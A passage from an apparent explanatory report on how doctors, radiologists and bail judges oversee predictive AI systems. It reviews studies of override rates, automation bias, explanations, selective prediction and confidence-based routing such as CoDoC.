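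These differences lasted, which would not happen by luck alone. A judge whose results in the first half of the period suggested a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half.

### Hiring managers and treatment guidelines

Less detailed studies of other professions have found similar results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who seemed to overrule the test more often than others with similar applicants ended up with worse hires. In the bail court, by contrast, judges' override rates were unrelated to their performance.

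In a 2021 study cited by Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and colleagues examined doctors who departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation. A departure makes sense if the patient would benefit from the treatment more or less than most people. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences of this kind did not justify most departures, and that many doctors did no better than chance. But a doctor may know of differences that nobody measured. Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

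### Why seeing a prediction may not help

In these studies, the researchers had to infer what people knew from what they did. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, controlled the information directly. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, drawn from 324 past patients, under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and a network's predictions
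- the X-ray and the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- all three.

Some radiologists read X-rays of different patients under each of the four conditions. Others read X-rays of the same patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings. A third group read each X-ray first without the predictions and then with them. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists provided the correct answers.

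The network's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the network's prediction would have reached 0.88. But showing radiologists the predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the predictions. The clinical history did help slightly, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the panel's answers.

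The predictions helped radiologists when the network was confident that nothing was wrong, or when the radiologists had been unsure beforehand. Radiologists did worse with the predictions when the network gave a middling probability, or when they had already been confident that the X-ray was clear.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' theorem that allows for two mistakes:

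new odds = (own odds)ᵈ × (likelihood ratio of the prediction)ᵇ

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, and works out the likelihood ratio for the network's evidence among patients who look the same to them. The best fit to the radiologists' estimates was *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, so the radiologists gave the network's evidence much less weight than their own. They also seemed to use the wrong likelihood ratio, as if the network's evidence were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

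Giving the network too little weight cannot by itself explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough is still better off than one who doesn't move. Treating the evidence as independent is more dangerous because it can move a radiologist in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 20% while the network estimates 25%. Judged against the 10% average, the network's estimate is evidence of the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But the network usually gives a higher figure to X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, so for this patient 25% is weak evidence against the condition, with a ratio of 0.8. The correct estimate is therefore 17%. A radiologist who makes both of the mistakes in the study would reach odds of (1/4)^0.88 × 3^0.26, or about 0.39, which is a risk of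 28%.

Distrust of the network does not seem to be the main reason. The radiologists had read about its accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without the network reliably predicted whether they would benefit from its predictions. According to a 2026 study that the researchers cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the predictions.

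The experiment's reference answers came from an expert panel, so it could not test a cue that experts cannot perceive. The panel had also read the clinical histories, which may have made the histories look more useful than they are.

With a hidden cue, treating the network's evidence as independent of the radiologist's would probably do less harm, because the two would overlap less. Giving the network's evidence too little weight would probably do more harm, because the radiologist has no other way to get that information.

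### Adapting advice instead of accepting or rejecting it

An overseer can respond to a risk score in only a few ways, but a doctor can change the parts of treatment advice separately. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how 228 American intensive-care physicians used such advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

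The AI system estimated the risk of death under 12 combinations of the two treatments. In the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than what the patients' own doctors had done. Its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment to see how physicians would respond to advice that was often poor. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

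| What the physicians saw | Chose a treatment with the top rating | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. It is less clear that the recommendation helped them, because physicians did not do significantly better with any of the three kinds of advice than with no advice.

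The recommendation changed what physicians chose. About 27% picked exactly the recommended treatment, and another 33% picked a neighbouring one, which differed slightly in either fluids or vasopressors but not both. When the advice was good, physicians chose neighbouring treatments much less often than they did without advice (21% against 49%). When it was poor, they chose them somewhat more often (39% against 26%), and those physicians were much more likely to choose a top-rated treatment than those who moved further from the recommendation. Several physicians said the advice made them think again about the patient.

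Physicians were less discerning about accepting advice outright. A recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly the treatment it recommended, and this effect was not clearly weaker when the treatment was poor.

If a hospital counted every departure from the recommendation as an override, the override rate in this group would be 73%. Nearly half of those departures were only one step from the recommendation.

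### What an override rate leaves out

Doctors override automatic warnings about prescriptions even more often. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which the rate ranged from 46% to 96%. Many of the warnings are not worth following. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers read the records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) to be clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all would have been right in most cases. The reviewers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably more useful than this.

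Doctors override some alerts too often. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) to be appropriate, many of them for patients whose kidney function had dipped only briefly below the limit for the drug. So doctors can override two sets of alerts at high rates and be mostly right about only one of them. In both cases, reviewers judged the overrides by reading records, which is weaker evidence than patient outcomes.

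The override rate also doesn't show whether overruling a risk score helped. Suppose two cardiologists each cancel 20 of the 100 flags in the earlier example, so both have an override rate of 20%. Every flagged patient has a 30% risk of dying, so 20 picked at random would include about six who die. If only one of the first cardiologist's 20 patients dies, that cardiologist probably knew something useful, but if ten of the second's die, the overrides did harm.

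The rate also says nothing about why people override. Singh and colleagues list five reasons:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but has no time or staff to act.
- A local rule requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

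For example, a nurse who has never started a patient on a particular heart drug may refer the patient to a cardiologist instead of following a recommendation to start it, even though the nurse thinks the recommendation is correct. If a company retrained its predictor to avoid such overrides, the predictor would stop making good recommendations that people find difficult to follow. Singh and colleagues developed this list while running a commercial system and have not yet reported tests of it.

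People's own interests also affect how often they overrule a predictor. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may find it easier to defend a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it.

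A low override rate is no more informative, because people who agreed with the predictor may have decided the same way without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI in the courts and concluded that such tools have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions. Only a comparison like Albright's, with similar cases decided without the predictor, can show how many decisions it changed.

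People may also override the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. A hospital that tracked only how often its staff stepped in would miss this.

### When the overseer cannot see the predictor's evidence

None of these studies tested overrides of a predictor known to use a hidden cue. The bail judges had a report listing every fact the algorithm used, and had learned how to calculate the score themselves, but most still did worse than the algorithm. A cardiologist who overrides a score because the trace looks normal has less information than the judges had, and will probably do worse.

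A stronger predictor is also harder for people to improve on. When the researchers replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. A network that finds new information in a heart trace may be even harder to improve on.

On the other hand, bail judges had unusually little private information. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the report. Hearings seldom lasted five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. A cardiologist who has examined the patient usually has much more private information, so more than 10% of cardiologists might improve on a predictor that reads only a heart trace. The emergency physicians in the bleeding study had such information, but it added little to a model's accuracy.

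The better judges had an advantage because they used facts that the algorithm did not have, and an overseer can still use such facts when the cue is hidden. It is harder to correct poor advice the way the sepsis physicians did. They could compare a treatment plan with a patient whose condition they understood, but a cardiologist cannot tell whether a score is accurate by looking at the trace.

A hospital can compare its overseers with a hidden-cue predictor when both act on the same share of patients, because the calculation needs only scores, decisions and outcomes. If patients are assigned to cardiologists by rota, the hospital can also estimate missing outcomes as the bail study did. But follow-up can prevent a death, so the hospital should count something that follow-up reveals but does not change, such as an already blocked artery.

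The hospital will also need many cases. The bail study had about 600 per judge, and its estimates were still generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. A department with five cardiologists could find out whether their overrides help as a group long before it could tell which of the five should be overriding the predictor.

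## What happens when people accept a wrong prediction

An overseer who usually accepts a predictor's output will sometimes accept a wrong prediction. Suppose the predictor estimates that two patients each have a 1% risk of dying within a year, the cardiologist sends both home, and both die. The first patient's ECG showed a heart attack in progress, which any cardiologist would recognise. The second patient's ECG looked normal, and nothing in the chart or the examination suggested danger.

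The cardiologist showed *automation bias* with the first patient, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should have shown it was wrong. Training might have prevented that mistake, but it could not have helped the second patient, because the cardiologist had no evidence against that score. In the invented hospital, six of the 600 patients scored at 1% died, exactly the number expected from their scores. If nobody had evidence against those six scores, accepting them was the right decision.

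The usual measures do not separate these two failures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, so a cardiologist who accepted all six scores would have over-relied six times. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) use a stricter measure, counting only cases in which a person judges correctly alone and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

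The stricter measure works well when people can do the task, but it is misleading when they are guessing. Untrained ophthalmologists picked the male eye from a pair of retinal photographs about half the time. A network with an AUC of 0.97 would be right on 970 of 1,000 pairs, and so would an ophthalmologist who always accepted its answer. On about 15 of the other 30 pairs, the ophthalmologist's first guess would have been right by luck, and the measure would count all 15 as automation bias.

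### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure automation bias by giving experts wrong advice about cases the experts can judge for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

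*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar experiment in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. Some of the marks were false.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear, without AI | The same scans rated clear, with AI |
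|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram figures do not include unaided reading, so part of the gap in accuracy between readings with right and wrong suggestions may exist because the right suggestions helped. The brain-scan figures include unaided reading, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

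In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Most of the cancers were therefore visible, but the readers missed many of them when the tool did not mark them. Their rate of eye fixations on these images fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so they may have looked at nearly as much as before but dismissed more of what they saw.

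False marks did less harm. On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the tool had placed three marks with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that image without the tool, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

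Pathologists seem to resist wrong advice better. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with a neural network's estimates. The network improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgement because of its wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

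Rosbach and colleagues also describe a common measure of how far advice moves people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40%, sees a network's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, though general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk gave it 0.54. A high weight does not by itself show bias, because the right weight may be close to 1 if a well-tested predictor uses a hidden cue and a cardiologist has no information beyond the ECG trace.

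All of these experiments planted far more errors than a hospital would accept from a real predictor, so they do not show how often automation bias harms patients. The planted errors were also ones that experts could detect. People would probably accept wrong predictions more often if they could not perceive the cue, since people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

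### Explanations

One proposed remedy is to show people what the predictor based its answer on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using 457 clinicians and descriptions of realistic cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious difficulty in breathing. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They saw two cases without a model's predictions and six with them. In three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

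Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations seemed to reduce this loss by about two points, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

In another experiment, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a network's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map could easily be due to chance.

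The best result for explanations comes from a 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers changed 30% of the network's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time when the recommendation came first, and 17.8% of the time with heat maps.

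Heat maps may help less in practice. The radiologists saw them only on their third reading of the same mammograms, at least a month after the second. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendations, but the heat maps probably still reflected what the network had originally found, so a radiologist could notice that the two did not match. When a network makes its own mistake, the heat map comes from the same mistake, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

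*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that may explain the mixed results. People accepted less wrong advice only when the explanations made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A heat map can make checking easier when a tumour is visible, because it shows the radiologist where to look. When a cardiologist can't see the cue in an ECG, the map highlights a stretch that looks normal, which gives the cardiologist no reason to accept or reject the score.

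### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another approach, *selective prediction*, hides the predictions most likely to be wrong and leaves those cases to people. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports that physicians and a network would do better together than either would alone if the network read chest X-rays first and left the uncertain ones to the physicians. Estimates like this combine decisions that people and networks made separately, so they assume that knowing the network abstained doesn't change a doctor's decision.

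In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of the three causes, or none, and each cause had its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without a model, then six with one. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were probably wrong.

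The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no real system could do. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and about 10% of the hidden ones were correct. The table shows how clinicians handled those 28 decisions.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatment but did not get it | Got treatment without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
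| The mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(The researchers estimated each column separately, so the error rates do not add up exactly to the overall accuracy.)

The wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and hiding the predictions recovered 5 of them. The gain came from fewer needless treatments. Clinicians still left about as many patients untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions, and clearly more than when they worked without a model. For acute respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may be a worse error than treating one needlessly.

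The clinicians seem to have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Some may have selected it without taking it in. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible predictions made some conditions come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat only the heart failure.

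A missing score can also be informative, depending on the rule for withholding scores. Suppose the invented hospital hides the scores of the 300 patients at 8% because they are neither clearly safe nor clearly in danger. A missing score then means a risk of 8%, above the hospital's average of 6%. A cardiologist who takes it to mean "no flag" would treat these patients like the 600 scored at 1%, although 24 of the 60 deaths occur among the 300. A hospital that withholds scores should therefore tell overseers the rule and how often patients without a score have the predicted outcome.

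When the cue is hidden, withholding a prediction also leaves the overseer with less information. The clinicians in the experiment could still use the history, laboratory results and X-ray, and the researchers took the correct diagnoses from physicians who reviewed the same patients' records. A cardiologist who sees a normal-looking ECG and has no private information can rely only on the average risk.

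### Confidence scores and judging first

Showing how confident the predictor is would keep more of the information. In an article by RSNA, a society of radiologists, Dratsch suggests doing this, teaching people how the system reaches its predictions, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if it began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. But probabilities can also confuse people. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did worse when the network gave an intermediate probability.

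Low confidence is a reason to reject a prediction only if the overseer can do better. Suppose a predictor is right on 60 of 100 low-confidence cases, a cardiologist would be right on 52 from the traces alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. A cardiologist who ignored the predictor on all 100 cases would correct about 21 of its mistakes but replace about 29 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The cardiologist would accept fewer wrong predictions, but accuracy on these cases would fall from 60% to 52%.

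Many hospitals could also ask overseers to commit to a judgement before they see the prediction. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of making people think harder about AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy mental effort.

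Judging cases before seeing the recommendation seemed to give the radiologists in Pesapane's study little protection against wrong recommendations. They changed a correct first reading to match an altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases. The rate of following the recommendation when it came first was 36.1%, although the two rates measure slightly different things. Heat maps again halved the rate, to 17.2%.

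People who judge a case before seeing a prediction may still not examine it again afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the system more than their first judgement.

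If cardiologists write down their own judgement before they see the predictor's score, they could wrongly reject the score more often when it depends on a cue they cannot perceive. A cardiologist who has just written "normal" may be reluctant to accept a high score. Writing the judgement first is still worth doing, because the hospital needs these judgements to test whether the cardiologist adds any information to the score.

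### Warnings and training

Warning people that a predictor makes mistakes can make them less likely to accept wrong advice without making them reject good advice, at least when the mistakes are easy to see. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system recommended an answer for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on 10, always for samples with the same 40/60 mix of colours.

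| What the students heard about the system | Errors on the 10 images with wrong advice | Errors on the same kind of image after the system was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The students did equally well on the other images whatever they had heard. The evidence that the wording matters is weak, since the difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. The clearest difference was between the first and last groups in the second half of the assisted images, because students who had heard nothing followed the wrong advice more often as the task went on.

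In a second experiment, with 198 people, a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also helped. In a third experiment, with 243 people, those who received both the warning and the advice still made more errors than those who worked without advice.

A warning works by making people look again, which does not help if they cannot see the error. Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time, and a warning leads a cardiologist to reject 50 of its answers without knowing which are wrong. On average, the cardiologist would reject 5 wrong answers and 45 correct ones.

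The evidence for training is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments compared people who had completed a training programme with people who had not. In the selective-prediction experiment, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before left 2 percentage points more patients untreated when the model deferred than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points more for the other clinicians. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

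When a predictor uses cues that people cannot perceive, training could teach its overseer to notice a misplaced electrode, a patient outside the tested population, or visible signs of a heart attack that the predictor missed. Training would not help the overseer catch a wrong score for a properly made recording that looks normal, unless researchers first found a way to make the cue visible.

### Why experience teaches the overseer little

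The students in Vicente and Matute's first experiment could judge each recommendation by looking at the sample. Those who had heard nothing about the system's accuracy followed many of its wrong recommendations even though they had noticed the errors. They later estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%.

Someone overseeing a predictor that relies on a hidden cue will not notice most of its errors. Suppose the predictor is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and the trace or chart shows the error for only 20 of them. A careful cardiologist who catches all 20 will see an error rate of 2% instead of 10%, because the other 80 errors look like correct predictions. The predictor will also seem most reliable on normal-looking traces, where the cardiologist is least able to catch its mistakes. That impression could make the cardiologist less careful with the 20 visible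 errors.

An overseer who accepts a wrong prediction could learn of the mistake from the outcome, but this is slow. A prediction of death within a year takes up to a year to check, and Taib and colleagues used three years of follow-up to confirm that some of their mammograms were normal. The overseer never learns some outcomes, because the patient moves away or nobody does the test that would reveal a missed disease.

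Even a cardiologist who hears about every death will have too few cases to learn much about whether the predictions are accurate. Suppose the cardiologist sees 20 patients a year with a predicted risk of 30%. If the predictor is accurate and treatment changes nothing, about six will die. If a change of equipment has made the predictor worse and these patients' true risk is now 15%, about three will die. But even with an accurate predictor, three or fewer would die in about one year out of nine. And if the cardiologist follows up these patients, three deaths instead of six might mean that the follow-up saved three people.

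## Choosing who decides

Overseers get too little feedback to learn which predictions to reject, so a hospital has to settle beforehand which decisions to leave to them. It can choose among six basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the overseer does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Sees the score and decides | Tests show that the overseer's private information improves decisions |
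| Listed facts | Follows the predictor unless a fact on an agreed list applies | A few known facts change the risk a lot, and the predictor lacks them |
| Combining rule | Records observations, which a formula combines with the score | The overseer notices useful things but weighs them inconsistently |
| Routing | Decides only the cases on which the predictor is unsure | The overseer is more accurate than the predictor on those cases |
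| Confirmatory test | Orders a second, independent measurement for every flagged patient and acts on the result | A good test exists and costs much less than a needless treatment |
| Predictor alone, with audits | Checks samples of past decisions | Overrides do more harm than good, and no suitable test exists |

### One example under each arrangement

Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a predictor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 160 of the ill people and 980 of the healthy ones. If the predictor acts alone, all 1,140 start treatment.

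Suppose an overseer with free override cannot see the predictor's cue and treats only flagged people whose records show a visible sign of disease. This keeps half of the true flags (80) and 30% of the false ones (294).

For the listed-facts rule, we assume one listed fact, such as a recent clear scan, that applies to 10 of the 160 true flags and 245 of the 980 false ones. Cancelling those flags leaves 150 true flags and 735 false ones.

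The result of routing depends on the scores, so suppose that 300 of the flagged people have high scores and 100 of them are ill. The other 840 have middling scores, and 60 of them are ill. The hospital treats the first group automatically and sends the second to the overseer, who again keeps half of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. In total, 130 true flags and 434 false ones remain.

A confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity leaves 144 and 49, at the cost of 1,140 tests.

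| Arrangement | Ill people treated | Ill people missed | Healthy people treated | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 160 | 40 | 980 | 0 |
| Free override on visible signs | 80 | 120 | 294 | 0 |
| Listed facts | 150 | 50 | 735 | 0 |
| Routing | 130 | 70 | 434 | 0 |
| Confirmatory test | 144 | 56 | 49 | 1,140 |

The best choice depends on how bad each outcome is. The next table shows the total harm under four sets of weights, where a false alarm (treating a healthy person) counts as 1.

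| Arrangement | Missed case 20, test 0.1 | Missed case 100, test 0.1 | Missed case 20, test 1 | Missed case 5, test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 1,780 | 4,980 | 1,780 | 1,180 |
| Free override on visible signs | 2,694 | 12,294 | 2,694 | 894 |
| Listed facts | 1,735 | 5,735 | 1,735 | 985 |
| Routing | 1,834 | 7,434 | 1,834 | 784 |
| Confirmatory test | 1,283 | 5,763 | 2,309 | 1,469 |

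A different option does best in each column, but free override on visible signs never does. The overseer removes 686 false flags but also 80 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The confirmatory test removes 931 false flags and 16 true ones. If each test is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, testing is better than using the predictor alone until a missed case is about 51 times as bad as a false alarm.

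A combining rule has no row in the table because its decisions depend on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If the overseer only reports whether the listed fact applies, the rule can calculate that 10 of the 255 flagged people with that fact are ill. It would cancel their flags if a missed case counts as much as 20 false alarms, but keep them if it counts as much as 100. An overseer who follows a fixed list would cancel them either way.

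Routing's better result in the last column is misleading because the hospital has set the decision threshold too low. If a missed case is only five times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above 1 in 6 (about 17%), but the average flagged person's risk is 14%. Treating only the 300 people with high scores, with no overseer, would result in a total harm of 700. So the threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is before anyone asks whether people can improve on the predictor.

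The confirmatory test's results depend on how well it works in flagged people, and it may work poorly when the predictor relies on a hidden cue. If the predictor detects a disease before the test can, the test will wrongly clear many people who are ill. With a sensitivity of 50% instead of 90%, the test would confirm only 80 true flags, and the total in the first column would rise from 1,283 to 2,563, well above the total for the predictor alone.

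Tuberculosis screening already uses this arrangement. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes centres where a radiologist or a program reads each chest X-ray solely to decide who should have Xpert, a genetic test that detects the bacteria.

### How often people and AI do better together

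Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and a predictor together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of experiments on it up to 2023, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

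| People with AI, compared with | Up to 2023, mostly older kinds of AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The second comparison is strict, since a hospital may not know in advance whether people or the AI system will be better. But the benefit of combining them depends heavily on which is better. In the first review, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the AI system was better.

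One experiment in the review used the same design to test people, an AI system, and the two together on several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI system with 73%, and people with the system's help with 69%. People alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

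An overseer who cannot see the cue and has no private information is like the people reading hotel reviews. A doctor who knows the patient well may be more like the bird-watchers.

In more than 95% of the systems in the first review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output (the free-override arrangement). Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did 0.22 better than the better of the person or the AI alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 worse to 0.87 better. The 2026 update also found better results when people and AI divided the work, but that finding is exploratory because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. AI agents also chose the update's papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

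### Routing cases by confidence

The best-known routing system is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. To set it up, a hospital needs three things for each past case: the predictor's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient was ill. For each score *z*, it then estimates what the hospital would gain by giving the case to the clinician:

gain(*z*) = *λ* · *f*₁(*z*) · [*c*₁(*z*) − *m*(*z*)] + (1 − *λ*) · *f*₀(*z*) · [*m*(*z*) − *c*₀(*z*)]

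Here *f*₁ and *f*₀ measure how common the score is among ill and healthy people, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the shares of those people whom the clinician calls ill. The value of *m* is 1 if the predictor flags patients with that score and 0 if it doesn't. The hospital chooses *λ*, between 0 and 1, to weight sensitivity against specificity. A case goes to the clinician if the gain is above zero. The system smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores because a hospital may have few past patients with the disease.

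The formula also gives a clear answer for a completely hidden cue. Suppose the clinician has no private information and cannot tell ill people from healthy people with the same score, so *c*₁ and *c*₀ have the same value *c*. For a flagged patient, the gain is then

(1 − *c*) · [(1 − *λ*) · *f*₀(*z*) − *λ* · *f*₁(*z*)]

This is above zero only if the predictor should not have flagged that score. In that case, moving the threshold would fix the mistake without the clinician.

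Routing did well on mammograms, where radiologists can see much of what matters. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
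| Radiologists, as usual | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduces false alarms, each mammogram needed 0.7 readings by a radiologist on average, instead of 2.1.

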